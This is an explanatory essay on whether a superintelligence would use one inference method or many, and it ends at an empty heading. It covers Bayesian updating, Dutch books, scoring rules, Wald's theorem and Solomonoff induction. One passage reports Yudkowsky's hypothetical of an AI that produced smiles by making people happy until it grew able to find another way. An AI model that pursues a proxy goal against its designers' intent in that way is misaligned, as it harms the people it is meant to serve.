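# Would a superintelligent reasoner use one method of inference or many?

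## The question and the ideas it needs

Inference is the step from a reasoner's evidence and background beliefs to a conclusion that goes beyond them. People do this in many ways: statisticians fit models, mathematicians look for proofs, and doctors often use rules of thumb. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that a single formal theory, usually probability theory, accounts for every method that works. Others regard probability theory as one useful tool among several. A superintelligence, meaning a reasoner far more capable than any human, would presumably lack the habits people form because their memories are small and their arithmetic is slow. So if there is one best method of inference, a superintelligence should be able to find it and use it.

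Suppose a superintelligent reasoner has until this evening to forecast whether it will rain tomorrow, judge whether a mathematical conjecture nobody has proved or refuted is true, and plan a route for a van delivering twenty parcels. Should it use one method for all three?

The tasks have little in common on the surface. The forecast depends on facts about the atmosphere that the reasoner has only partly observed, and more observation would help. The axioms of mathematics already settle the conjecture, if they settle it at all, so the reasoner has to work out the answer rather than observe more. For the route, the reasoner has a complete map with exact driving times, so none of the facts are uncertain. But twenty stops can be visited in about 2.4 billion billion orders, and a machine that checked a billion every second would need about 77 years to check them all.

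### Standard, method and machinery

Reasoning could be unified at the level of its standard, its method or its machinery. A standard is a criterion that scores the output of any reasoning method, whether or not anyone can follow the standard as a procedure. A method is a procedure that takes evidence and background beliefs and returns predictions or degrees of belief. The machinery is whatever runs the method, such as a brain, a neural network or a program on a chip.

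One simple way to score the rain forecast is to square the difference between the reasoner's degree of belief in rain and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A degree of belief of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. The same rule applies to the conjecture if someone settles it. A route is neither true nor false, but the reasoner can score it by driving time. It can also score all three outputs by how well they serve its goals, so a common standard is at least conceivable.

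This implies nothing about method. To forecast well, the reasoner might simulate the atmosphere forward from today's pressure readings. That simulation is useless for the conjecture, where the reasoner might instead test small cases, look for a counterexample and compare the statement with proven theorems. A shortest route exists on the map even if no procedure finds it before the van has to leave. Yudkowsky (2018) has this kind of gap in mind when he separates laws from tools in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*.

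A single method of inference can run on different machines, with varying efficiency. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) make this point about sorting algorithms in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*. A reasoner could use one rule to forecast rain, prove a conjecture and plan a route on three separate devices, each built for its task. Conversely, an ordinary laptop runs a weather model, a theorem prover and a route planner on one processor, though the three programs use different methods. Finding a single network inside an AI system therefore doesn't show that the system uses a single method.

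Some researchers reject even the common standard. Oldenburg and colleagues describe a dispute between "intelligence realists", who expect one universal process behind all intelligence, and "pluralists", who expect many processes that cannot be ranked on one scale. One of their cases is the desert ant, which finds its way home over featureless ground by keeping track of the distances and directions it has walked. This technique would work very badly in a forest full of obstacles and landmarks. The realist answers that ants and humans use different means to solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, so the same standard applies to both. The pluralist denies that they share a standard, because "path planning" is an analyst's description of the behaviour of creatures that have no such problem in view. This objection matters little for the delivery van, because whoever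 sends out the van has said what counts as a good route, but it is a stronger objection to a claim about all possible tasks.

### Credences and Bayesian updating

Most proposals for a single method start from probability. Bayesian epistemology, named after the eighteenth-century statistician Thomas Bayes, studies beliefs that come in degrees. Its practitioners call a degree of belief a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. The more strongly someone believes that it will rain tomorrow, the more willing they are, or should be, to bet on it.

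According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core rules. The first is that a reasoner's credences at any one moment must be coherent, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability. No credence can be negative, the credences in a set of mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case must sum to 1, and the credence in a statement must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. A forecaster with a credence of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain is incoherent, since the two sum to 1.05. The second rule is Bayesian updating. When evidence arrives, the reasoner sets the credence in every possibility it excludes to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again.

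An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* gives the arithmetic. A student at a certain university has high grades. How probable is it that she will take a philosophy class at some point? The registrar reports that 35% of all students do, so before anyone looks at her grades the credence is 0.35. This is the prior, the credence that a reasoner holds before the evidence in question arrives. The philosophy department reports that 25% of the students in its classes have high grades. That figure is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Across the whole campus 20% of students have high grades. With H for "she takes philosophy" and E for "she has high grades", Bayes' theorem gives

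P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E) = 0.35 × 0.25 / 0.20 = 0.4375

where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. The credence rises from 0.35 to about 0.44.

Counting the students shows why. Out of 400 students, 140 take philosophy, and 35 of those have high grades. Of the other 260, 45 have high grades. Learning that she has high grades rules out the 320 students without them. Of the 80 who remain, 35 take philosophy, so the credence that she does becomes 35/80, or 0.4375. The proportions among those 80 are the same as before. The credence rose because high grades are more common among philosophy students (25%) than among the rest (about 17%). If the two rates had been equal, it would have stayed at 0.35.

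The registrar supplied the prior in this case. Many questions have no such source, and the two rules allow a reasoner to start with almost any prior.

### One reasoner, or many reasoners

That freedom matters to the question of whether different, very capable reasoners would converge on the same method. This question is easy to confuse with whether a single reasoner would use one method for all three tasks, but answering one doesn't settle the other.

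Consider two reasoners who watch a coin land tails nine times and must state a credence that the tenth toss will also be tails. Both update in the Bayesian way. The first began by treating all 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses as equally probable. Only two of those sequences open with nine tails, and they differ in the last toss, so this reasoner's credence is 1/2, as if the nine tosses had never happened. The second began by treating each possible number of tails, from none to ten, as equally probable, which gives each number a share of 1/11, and then split each share evenly among the sequences with that number. Ten tails can come about in only one way, so that sequence keeps its whole 1/11. Nine tails and one head can come about in ten ways, so nine tails followed by a head gets 1/110. The second reasoner's credence in a tenth tail is

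(1/11) / (1/11 + 1/110) = 10/11

Both reasoners are coherent and update correctly by the same method, yet they disagree about as sharply as two people watching the same coin can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians accept both starting points as rational, while objective Bayesians hold that further principles single out the correct one. If the subjective Bayesians are right, two superintelligences could use the same method on the same evidence and still reach different conclusions.

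The opposite combination, in which each reasoner uses many methods but all reasoners use the same ones, is also possible. This could happen if simulation really is best for weather, proof search for conjectures and some clever search for routes, and every sufficiently capable reasoner discovers this. Differences in hardware might still lead reasoners to use different methods, since even the realists whom Oldenburg and colleagues describe can allow that different systems are optimal under different resource limits.

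A commenter on *Against strong bayesianism* (Ngo, 2020) expects a different kind of convergence, in which any good AI design tends towards Solomonoff induction, or something like it, as computing power becomes infinite. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction over all computable hypotheses, with more prior weight on those that shorter programs can express. No machine will reach that limit, so how much the prediction implies about real machines depends on how they differ from machines at the limit.

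### Bounded and unbounded reasoners

A bounded reasoner has finite time, memory and data. Every physical reasoner is bounded, and a superintelligence would be too. The van example shows how little extra speed can help. A machine a billion times faster than the one that needed 77 years for twenty stops could, in the same 77 years, check every order of twenty-six stops but not of twenty-seven. A planner that needs an answer by the evening has to skip nearly all the orders. It might send the van to the nearest remaining stop each time, then swap pairs of stops for as long as the swaps shorten the trip. This method is quick but may miss the shortest route.

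An unbounded reasoner is an imaginary one without such limits, so it would check every order. Its advantage is greater with the conjecture. Under the axioms of probability, every logical truth has a probability of 1, and no statement is more probable than something that follows from it. If the conjecture follows from axioms the reasoner is certain of, the reasoner must also be certain of the conjecture from the outset, without a proof, to be coherent. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. An unbounded reasoner can meet it, so a conjecture that the axioms settle is never an open question for it.

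The bounded reasoner has no proof and needs a credence by the evening. If it settles on 0.8 and the axioms in fact prove or refute the conjecture, it is incoherent, though 0.8 may be the most sensible credence it can reach. If it then finds a proof after another hour of thought, it moves to 1 without having observed anything new about the world, so the rule for updating on evidence does not obviously cover the change. The conjecture is therefore the hardest of the three tasks for the standard Bayesian account, even though it looks the most purely logical.

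Bayesians have long known that they are describing an ideal. Hájek and Lin (2017) observe that traditional epistemology typically studies what humans know and believe, whereas Bayesian epistemology studies an ideally rational agent. Leonard Jimmie Savage, a statistician who helped found the theory of subjective probability, thought the theory should not be taken too literally because it describes ideally consistent behaviour (quoted in Bruinsma, Foong and Turner, 2021). A superintelligence would not closely resemble either the human or the ideal agent. It would be much better than people at all three tasks, but it would still have to decide what not to compute.

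### The history of the question and the main positions

The search for a single logic of induction is older than the interest in superintelligence. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap spent most of his working time on it from 1942 until his death in 1970. In *On Inductive Logic*, he treated probability, in one of the word's two main senses, as a logical relation between two sentences, the degree to which one confirms the other. By 1952 he had a family of methods rather than one, and he compared choosing a new method to replacing a saw or a car, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. In 1963 Hilary Putnam replied in *‘Degree of confirmation’ and inductive logic* with a proof that any such method, if computable in a certain sense, must fail to learn some computable pattern. Carnap took up Putnam's suggestion that the right way to accept or reject a hypothesis might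 depend on which hypotheses scientists had proposed, and in what order. Half a century later the argument revived on blogs and forums, partly among people who wanted to know how advanced AI would reason. The writer David Chapman, quoted in *What Bayesianism taught me*, complained that "pop Bayesianism" was common sense behind a formula. A reply on the blog Slate Star Codex, *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"*, defended it as a middle way between certainty and doubt about everything. The blogger nostalgebraist (2017) attacked what he called strong Bayesianism in *Bayes a kinda sorta masterpost*, and at least one reader protested that this was a straw man.

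Strong Bayesianism is the view that Bayesian probability is the single correct account of all inductive reasoning and explains why other methods work when they do. A strong Bayesian need not expect anyone to carry out the exact calculation. In a statement quoted by Ngo, Yudkowsky claims that probability theory will explain both the successes and the failures of whatever approximation a reasoner uses. Weak Bayesianism is only the view that Bayesian techniques are very often the right ones to use.

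Frequentists tie probability to how often an event occurs in the long run. The defender of frequentism in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* also objects that Bayesian epistemology ignores limits on computation. Other critics keep credences but loosen one of the two core rules, and Ngo describes two such views in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*. In Garrabrant induction, also called logical induction, credences become coherent only as thinking time grows without bound. Radical probabilists require coherence at each moment but let a reasoner revise its credences in ways other than Bayes' rule, because further thought can reveal new implications of old beliefs.

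Chapman goes further than any of them and, in an exchange that Yudkowsky reproduces, describes rationality as a bag of tricks that work better in some situations than in others. Ngo treats Bayesianism as the theory of a special case, in which a reasoner has already constructed all the relevant hypotheses, exactly one of them is completely true, and the reasoner only has to choose between them.

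## A standard for all reasoning and a method to follow

Chapman's "bag of tricks" view seems to flatly contradict Yudkowsky's view that probability theory explains why reasoning succeeds or fails. In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, Yudkowsky argues that much of the dispute comes from two habits of thought. A toolbox thinker collects techniques, learns where each one works, and suspects that anyone who talks of a single best way doesn't know the other tools. A law thinker looks for facts that hold whichever technique people use, including facts about which result would be best, even if no usable procedure reaches it.

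### Laws and toolboxes

Yudkowsky's main example is a maze. Every maze with a way through has at least one shortest path, but a walker at a junction doesn't know which branch lies on it. The walker can instead follow the left-hand rule, which is to keep the left hand on the wall while walking. If walls connect the entrance to the exit, the rule leads out, even for someone who can't remember where they have been. If the maze's owner truthfully says that the next right turn lies on the shortest path, a walker who relies on the left-hand rule should still turn left, because departing from the rule once can leave them circling an island of walls forever.

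The length of a path doesn't depend on how the walker found it, so we can compare the left-hand rule with a phone app that counts steps and draws a map by how much longer each one's path is than the shortest route. Yudkowsky also uses the Carnot cycle, an idealised engine with the highest efficiency that physics allows between two given temperatures. Engineers can't build one, but they can measure a real engine against it and look for where heat escapes. He thinks Bayesian updating is the same kind of standard for reasoning, because no other update has a higher expected score. The wiki entry *Law-Thinking* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument took place, compares the laws to physics and the usable approximations to engineering.

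Yudkowsky concedes that the shortest path need not be the best one. Someone in a wheelchair should avoid a short path with stairs, and a cyclist might get to the exit fastest by riding around the outside. Calling the shortest path the best requires the premise that only length matters. Any claim about the best way to reason needs a similar premise about which qualities matter.

His example of the misunderstanding is a Twitter exchange between Chapman and the writer Julia Galef. Chapman defined rationalism as any claim that there is an ultimate criterion of correct or optimal thinking, and described it as belief in "one weird trick". Galef replied that she believed in one correct model in theory, which no single rule could approximate in practice, and in collections of tricks that bring people closer to it, such as taking more small risks. Galef thus accepts a single standard and many methods,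 and Chapman's remark about the bag of tricks contradicts her position only if he also means to reject the standard. He came close to rejecting it when he suggested that they might really disagree about whether an ideal that nobody can reach, even in principle, is good to have.

### Normative and prescriptive models

Galef had also quoted a paper on the distinction between normative and prescriptive models, which Chapman said was new to him and possibly the key. The distinction is standard in the psychology of judgment, and *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* (Baron, 2012) explains it briefly. A normative model is a standard for evaluating judgments. If people estimate the population of a city, the normative model is the right answer. If they state probabilities, it might be a formula that penalises distance from the outcome, or a check that events they call 80%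 likely happen 80% of the time. A prescriptive model is a design for improving judgment, such as a rule of thumb that a teacher passes on or a sensible default on a pension form. Psychologists also build descriptive models of how people actually judge, to see where and why people fall short of the standard.

Most normative models in the field don't specify steps to follow, and Baron warns that they can be self-defeating if people treat them as instructions. The usual standard for decisions is to maximise expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value weighted by its probability. But the calculation takes time, and spending that time can lose more utility than the calculation gains over a simple rule of thumb. Someone who insisted on calculating every choice would then do worse by the standard they were trying to meet. Sometimes, though, the standard is easy to apply directly.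 Asking which option is best overall for everyone affected can be quicker than weighing several principles against each other.

So an ideal that no one can reach can still be useful for evaluating a method, even if it is no use to the person following the method. This answers Chapman's worry about unreachable ideals, but it doesn't yet show that there is one ideal for all inference, or that it is Bayesian.

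### The argument for a single standard

The usual case has five steps.

1. Every method of inference, whatever happens inside it, ends in credences or in choices based on them.
2. Credences are better the closer they are to the truth, and choices are better the more they achieve.
3. A reasoner should not settle for an answer if some alternative does better in every possible state of the world. If no alternative does better everywhere, the reasoner should prefer the answer that it expects to do best.
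4. Under stated conditions, some alternative beats every incoherent set of credences, every departure from Bayesian updating, and every decision procedure that is neither Bayesian nor a limit of Bayesian ones.
5. The Bayesian answer is therefore the standard for judging all methods.

The fourth step contains the mathematics. Its supporters argue for it with theorems about bets, about scores and about decision procedures.

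### Dutch books

Suppose the superintelligence that has to forecast tomorrow's weather runs two models. One specialises in approaching rain and assigns a credence of 0.6 to rain. The other specialises in dry spells and assigns a credence of 0.6 to no rain. The superintelligence adopts both numbers. If its credences guide its bets, it regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the superintelligence gets $1 back and loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

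A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a bookmaker can find such a set against any credences that violate the axioms of probability. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that, with suitable limits on the allowed bets, nobody can make a Dutch book against credences that obey the axioms.

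The link to rationality is less clear. The reasoner could refuse to bet. It might also meet a foolish bookmaker who buys the two tickets instead of selling them, in which case its incoherence earns it a sure 20 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". He repairs the argument by letting reasoners accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Coherent reasoners can then collect sure gains too, so incoherence has no advantage to offset its risk.

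The conjecture is a harder case. Suppose it follows from the axioms, but the reasoner's credence in it is 0.8. A bookmaker who has the proof can pay the reasoner 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the conjecture is true, so the reasoner is certain to lose 20 cents. This shows an error in the reasoner's credences, but only to someone who has already done the mathematics. Since 0.8 may still be sensible without the proof, the Encyclopedia uses cases like this to question whether incoherent credences are always irrational.

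Steinhardt, in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, is unimpressed by the argument. He imagines a trader about to run code that will earn thousands of dollars, and a colleague who interrupts to demand a check that no subset of the trades loses money. Steinhardt thinks the trader would do better to write the next profitable program. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that if a rule inherently leads to Dutch books, some of its answers must be wrong, even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge. He wasn't proposing that anyone run checks like the colleague's.

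The weather models support a credence of 0.6 in rain and a credence of 0.6 in no rain. These can't both be right, which is Yudkowsky's point, but a Dutch book doesn't show how to correct them. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain would avoid a Dutch book, and so would 0.4 and 0.6, or 0.99 and 0.01.

The argument also does not cover updating. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Ian Hacking with pointing out in 1967 that it covers only credences held at one moment. In the earlier example of the student with high grades, Bayes' rule moves the credence that she will take philosophy from 0.35 to 0.4375. A reasoner that jumps to 0.60 instead is coherent both before and after the jump. To exploit the jump, a bookmaker has to place bets at two different times, as in Talbott's (2008) three-wager example in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*.

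In the student's case, the bookmaker makes two deals with the reasoner before anyone sees her grades. He buys a ticket from the reasoner for 43.75 cents that pays $1 if she takes philosophy, and they agree to cancel this deal if her grades aren't high. He also sells the reasoner a ticket for 3.25 cents that pays 16.25 cents if her grades are high. The reasoner thinks both prices are fair, since its credence in high grades is 0.20. If her grades aren't high, the reasoner loses the 3.25 cents. If they are, it buys back the philosophy ticket for 60 cents, which is 16.25 cents more than it sold it for, and makes 13 cents on the grades ticket, so it still loses 3.25 cents overall.

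This works only if the bookmaker knows the reasoner's plan in advance. In a 2019 abstract listed on PhilArchive, J. Dmitri Gallow adds that the theorems behind such schemes require substantial assumptions about what evidence might arrive.

### Expected scores

Bets measure indirectly how close a reasoner's credences are to the truth, but a reasoner could also score this directly. In the example of the two weather models, we can penalise each credence by its squared distance from the outcome. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather then receive a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 receive only 0.50, so the incoherent pair does worse in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the general theorem. If a score is continuous and strictly proper, every incoherent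 set of credences has a coherent rival that does better in every possible state of the world, and no coherent set has such a rival.

A score is strictly proper if every coherent reasoner expects its own credences, and no others, to get the best result. For the squared penalty this takes one line. A reasoner with credence p that reports x expects a penalty of

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

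The last term doesn't depend on x, and the squared term is zero only when x equals p, so a reasoner minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its actual credence. If the penalty were instead the distance between the report and the outcome, a reasoner with a credence of 0.4375 would expect to do best by reporting 0.

The same calculation applies to updating. Of the 80 students with high grades, 35 take philosophy, so the Bayesian credence for each is 0.4375. A reasoner that adopts this credence for all 80 has an average penalty of 0.246, compared with 0.254 if it stays at 0.35 and 0.273 if it jumps to 0.60. In *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006), Greaves and Wallace proved a general version: under certain conditions, Bayesian updating is the only updating rule that maximises expected epistemic utility, meaning the expected value of one's credences as credences. *Reviving an old argument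 for Conditionalization* (2023) gives a similar argument from three premises: accuracy is the only basic value of a credence, the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, and a reasoner with new evidence should use its old credences to weigh the possibilities that the evidence leaves open. The piece revives an argument that its writer had first proposed with Hannes Leitgeb and then abandoned.

These results make Yudkowsky's claim about updating precise, but they also limit it, because the expectation is calculated from the reasoner's own prior. The two reasoners who watched a coin land tails nine times gave credences of 1/2 and 10/11 to a tenth tail. The first expects a penalty of 0.25 for itself and 0.42 for the second. The second expects 0.08 for itself and 0.25 for the first. Each expects the other to do worse, and the theorem applies to both. The coherence result is stronger, since incoherent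 credences do worse than some coherent alternative in every possible state. *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* draws the same contrast between the standard defences of coherence and of updating. Unlike the Carnot limit, which holds for every engine no matter who measures it, the limit on expected score holds only relative to the reasoner's own prior, and a rival with a better prior can easily score better.

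Even strict propriety depends on what the reasoner values. Ben Levinstein objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that how much a question matters can depend on its answer. An inaccurate flood forecast may matter twice as much if the flood comes. If the penalty is the squared error, doubled when there is a flood, a reasoner with a credence of 0.5 in a flood minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 2/3. Such a score isn't strictly proper, and the proof that incoherent credences always do worse no longer works. A defender can reply that the reasoner should keep 0.5 as its credence and let the harm from flooding affect only what it does. This is sensible, but it separates accuracy from usefulness, so credences are no longer judged simply by how well they serve the reasoner's goals.

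### The complete class theorem

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald compared whole procedures instead of single credences. Suppose a coin is either heads-heavy, landing heads three times in four, or tails-heavy, landing tails three times in four. The reasoner sees one toss and must guess the coin's type using one of four simple rules.

| Rule | Chance of error if the coin is heads-heavy | Chance of error if it is tails-heavy |
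|---|---|---|
| Guess the type that matches the toss | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Always guess heads-heavy | 0 | 1 |
| Always guess tails-heavy | 1 | 0 |
| Guess the type opposite to the toss | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Matching the toss beats guessing the opposite, whichever type the coin is. No rule beats matching, always guessing heads-heavy, or always guessing tails-heavy for both types of coin, and each of these three is what some Bayesian would do. A reasoner whose prior credence in a heads-heavy coin is between 1/4 and 3/4 expects to make the fewest errors by matching the toss. With a prior above 3/4, it should always guess heads-heavy, since a single tail isn't enough to change its mind, and with a prior below 1/4, it should always guess tails-heavy.

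Wald's complete class theorem generalises this. Under certain conditions, every rule that no other rule beats is Bayesian for some prior, or a limit of rules that are. One can see why by plotting each rule as a point whose coordinates are its two error rates. A reasoner can reach any point in the area these points enclose by choosing between rules at random, and the unbeaten rules lie along the edge nearest to zero errors. Through each point on that edge, one can draw a straight line with the whole area on the side away from zero errors, and the slope of the line gives the prior for which that rule is best.

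The theorem's conditions matter more when there are infinitely many possible states. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* (2025), written by a frequentist, points out that the theorem typically needs a compact set of states (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its own edges) and a convex loss, or something similar. The theorem also tends to let in improper priors, which are not probabilities because their total weight is infinite. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) handles the conditions differently, using a number system with infinitesimals, positive quantities smaller than any ordinary fraction. In that system, the procedures that no rival beats everywhere by a fixed margin are exactly those whose average loss, for some prior, comes within an infinitesimal of the minimum. The theorem can therefore be very general if one accepts a very broad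 idea of a prior.

But no rule beats "always guess heads-heavy", even though it ignores the evidence, because any rule that sometimes guesses tails-heavy will sometimes be wrong about a heads-heavy coin. It would remain unbeaten even after a thousand tosses, since a Bayesian who was sure enough at the start would still choose it. Now take a rule that matches the toss nine times in ten and otherwise guesses the opposite. Its chance of error is 0.30 for both types of coin, so always matching the toss beats it, and it doesn't count as Bayesian. Most people would still rather use it than the rule that ignores the evidence.

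Steinhardt makes this objection in general terms. In his view, the theorem identifies local optima, procedures that can't be improved anywhere without getting worse somewhere else, and many local optima are horrible. He would prefer a procedure that is slightly beatable but close to the best overall, and he wants advice on how to find one. Frequentist statistics offers some, such as the minimax rule, which picks the procedure whose worst case is least bad. For the coin, it selects matching the toss, without needing a prior. Yudkowsky replied that he understood this theorem the least of the standard ones. He added that he would take the objection seriously if someone showed that the Bayesian procedures win only unfairly, in the way that "buy the winning lottery ticket" beats every sensible plan.

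### Explanation or redescription

Strong Bayesians go further than the five-step argument and hold that non-Bayesian methods work by approximating the Bayesian answer. In the exchange with Steinhardt, Yudkowsky calls Bayesianism a background epistemology rather than a toolbox of algorithms. One commenter offered a counterexample from causal inference. The FCI algorithm recovers the causal structure behind a set of variables from the pattern of independence among them. For at least one simple pattern, the commenter knew of nobody who could write down the likelihood that a Bayesian analysis would need. He couldn't see what a Bayesian explanation would add, though he didn't claim that none exists.

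*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* uses two better-known methods as examples. Least squares fits a line to data by minimising the sum of the squared errors. Its estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated samples, and for that reason no proper prior yields exactly the same estimates. A Bayesian can only approach them by using wider and wider priors. Statisticians have a non-Bayesian reason to trust least squares, the Gauss–Markov theorem, which states that it has the smallest variance of any linear unbiased method under certain assumptions about the errors. The other example, David Cox's proportional hazards model, is a standard way of analysing survival times. It has a Bayesian justification, but only with a prior so strange that nobody would have started from it. The critic says that in both cases the Bayesian version looks like an approximation of the standard method.

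A Bayesian commenter replied that the difference shouldn't matter in practice. If least squares returned a coefficient of a trillion, he would assume he had made a mistake, and a very wide but proper prior captures that reaction while leaving ordinary estimates almost unchanged. This is a fair point, and a Bayesian account is useful here because it reveals an assumption hidden in least squares (that absurdly large coefficients are as plausible as moderate ones) and shows when that assumption will cause trouble.

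The coin example shows how to tell an explanation from a redescription. "Match the toss" and "always guess heads-heavy" are both Bayesian, so being Bayesian doesn't explain why the first rule is good and the second is bad. They differ in their priors. A strong Bayesian can say that good methods approximate Bayesian reasoning from a good prior. This may well be true, but then the quality of the prior explains most of why those methods are good, and the theorems don't measure that quality. The complete class theorem therefore shows that many good methods can be redescribed in Bayesian terms, but we have to work out case by case whether the redescription explains anything, as with the trillion.

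Some frequentist guarantees don't depend on the prior being right. Steinhardt describes a gambler who hears advisers' bets before each horse race. The gambler's regret is the difference between his total loss and that of the best adviser. Some algorithms keep this regret small however the races turn out, even with a billion advisers whose errors are correlated. In Steinhardt's comparison, the frequentist assumes that at least one of the available models predicts well and promises to do almost as well as that one, while the Bayesian assumes that the data came from the prior and promises to do at least as well as any other method.

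Yet when the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, Steinhardt's algorithm is ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose the gambler starts with equal credence in each of a billion advisers. The combined forecast then gives any sequence of results at least a billionth of the probability that the best adviser gave it. The total shortfall is therefore at most about 30 in base-2 logarithms, however many races there are. The same calculation has both a Bayesian and a frequentist justification. With other measures of error, the strategies that achieve the guarantee are not Bayesian updating.

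Yudkowsky doubted that guarantees of this kind would help where he most wanted them. He described an AI that had always produced smiles by making people happy, until it became intelligent enough to find another way. A good record on past data would not protect against this. Steinhardt replied that a reasoner that assumes nothing has to fear that moving a speck of dust will destroy the universe, and that Bayesians don't solve this problem by giving such possibilities a low prior. He seems right that neither side can get safety without assumptions. The frequentist has to assume that one of the advisers will go on being good, and the Bayesian has to build that assumption into the prior.

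### What the theorems leave open

All of these results take the prior as given. *Contra Yudkowsky’s Ideal Bayesian* argues that an ideal reasoner most needs guidance in choosing the prior, and proposes two tests that don't depend on coherence. The reasoner should approach the truth as data accumulate, and its probabilities should be calibrated, so that what it calls 95% likely happens about 95% of the time. Every coherent Bayesian expects to be calibrated, even with a terrible prior, whereas some frequentist methods guarantee calibration with a finite amount of data under weak assumptions. A commenter asked why anyone's prior would be so far from the truth. The critic replied that a subjectivist's prior is just an earlier posterior, so assuming it is close to the truth means assuming that learning has already succeeded.

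The same commenter said that a reasoner should want both coherence and calibration, and that Bayesianism might be a special case of a more general law. The critic thinks that finite-sample calibration and coherence can conflict, and suspects that there is no unique optimal framework, only good properties that a method has or lacks. If that is correct, the argument for a single standard fails at its second step, because closeness to the truth consists of several properties and no formula determines how to trade them off. The objection isn't decisive, because a strictly proper score already rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. But the score can't guarantee in advance that a particular prior will do well.

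The theorems also take the list of hypotheses as given. In Wald's setting, the list already contains every state the world could be in. If the coin is fair, a reasoner that considers only the heads-heavy and tails-heavy types will usually become confident in one of them after many tosses, even though both are wrong. The most ambitious response is Solomonoff induction, which includes every computable hypothesis.

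These proofs also ignore the time and resources that computing takes. Steinhardt says that, given any decision rule and unlimited computing power, he could produce a Bayesian rule that does better. But the superintelligence that has to send out a van by this evening can do only a limited amount of computing before then. Someone could include a penalty for computing in the score, but the best procedure would then depend on the machine, and the theorems about credences wouldn't identify it.

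A single standard therefore allows many different methods. The superintelligence can simulate the weather, search for proofs and swap stops on a delivery route, and the theorems don't require it to replace these with one procedure. The restriction applies where methods answer the same question. If one weather model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.4, the reasoner can keep using both, but it needs a single credence in rain before it acts. It could average them to get 0.5, or trust the model with the better record. The standard requires it to reconcile the models in some such way, as far as it can, and the weight each model deserves again depends on the prior.

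## Solomonoff induction as the candidate for a universal method

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed a way to choose the hypotheses and the prior, both of which the theorems about bets and scores take as given. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, claim that he solved the problem of inductive reasoning in much the same sense that classical logic solves the problem of deductive reasoning. If they are right, there is one best method for predicting anything, and a superintelligence would have reason to approximate it as closely as possible.

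### How the method works

A reasoner that uses Solomonoff induction first encodes everything it observes as a string of bits, so any question about the future becomes a question about which bits come next. To forecast rain, for example, it might encode years of pressure readings, with a 1 after each day's readings if it rained and a 0 if it didn't.

The hypotheses are programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. It reads the program from left to right and prints bits that it can't erase. A program fits the evidence if its output begins with the bits observed so far.

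A program of length ℓ bits gets a prior weight of 2^−ℓ. This is the probability of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular ten-bit program comes up once in 1,024 tries, and every extra bit halves the chance. The total weight behind a string x is

M(x) = sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

where each program counts only once, without any padding at the end. To predict the next bit, the reasoner compares the programs that continue x with a 1 and those that continue it with a 0:

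P(next bit is 1 | x) = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

Suppose a toy machine has only four programs.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 2 | 8/32 | 000000… |
| Repeat 01 | 3 | 4/32 | 010101… |
| Repeat 001 | 4 | 2/32 | 001001… |
| Print three 0s, then 1s forever | 5 | 1/32 | 000111… |

All four programs print a 0 first, so observing a 0 eliminates none of them. Only "repeat 01" prints a 1 next, so the reasoner's credence in a 1 is 4/15. A second 0 eliminates "repeat 01", and the credence in a 1 falls to 2/11. A third 0 eliminates "repeat 001". The two remaining programs have weights in the ratio 8 to 1, so the reasoner's credence in another 0 is 8/9. This is ordinary Bayesian updating in which the evidence has a probability of either 0 or 1 under each hypothesis.

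A program can also describe a random source. To simulate a biased coin, it reads extra random bits from its input before printing each toss. The full sum therefore covers every computable probability distribution as well as every computable sequence.

On a universal machine the reasoner never becomes certain, because infinitely many programs fit any finite evidence. Among the programs that fit a run of 0s, one that prints a million 0s and then a 1 is shorter than one that switches after 982,093, because "a million" has a shorter description. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the reasoner therefore assigns slightly more probability to an exception after a million identical observations than after 982,093.

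### The convergence theorem

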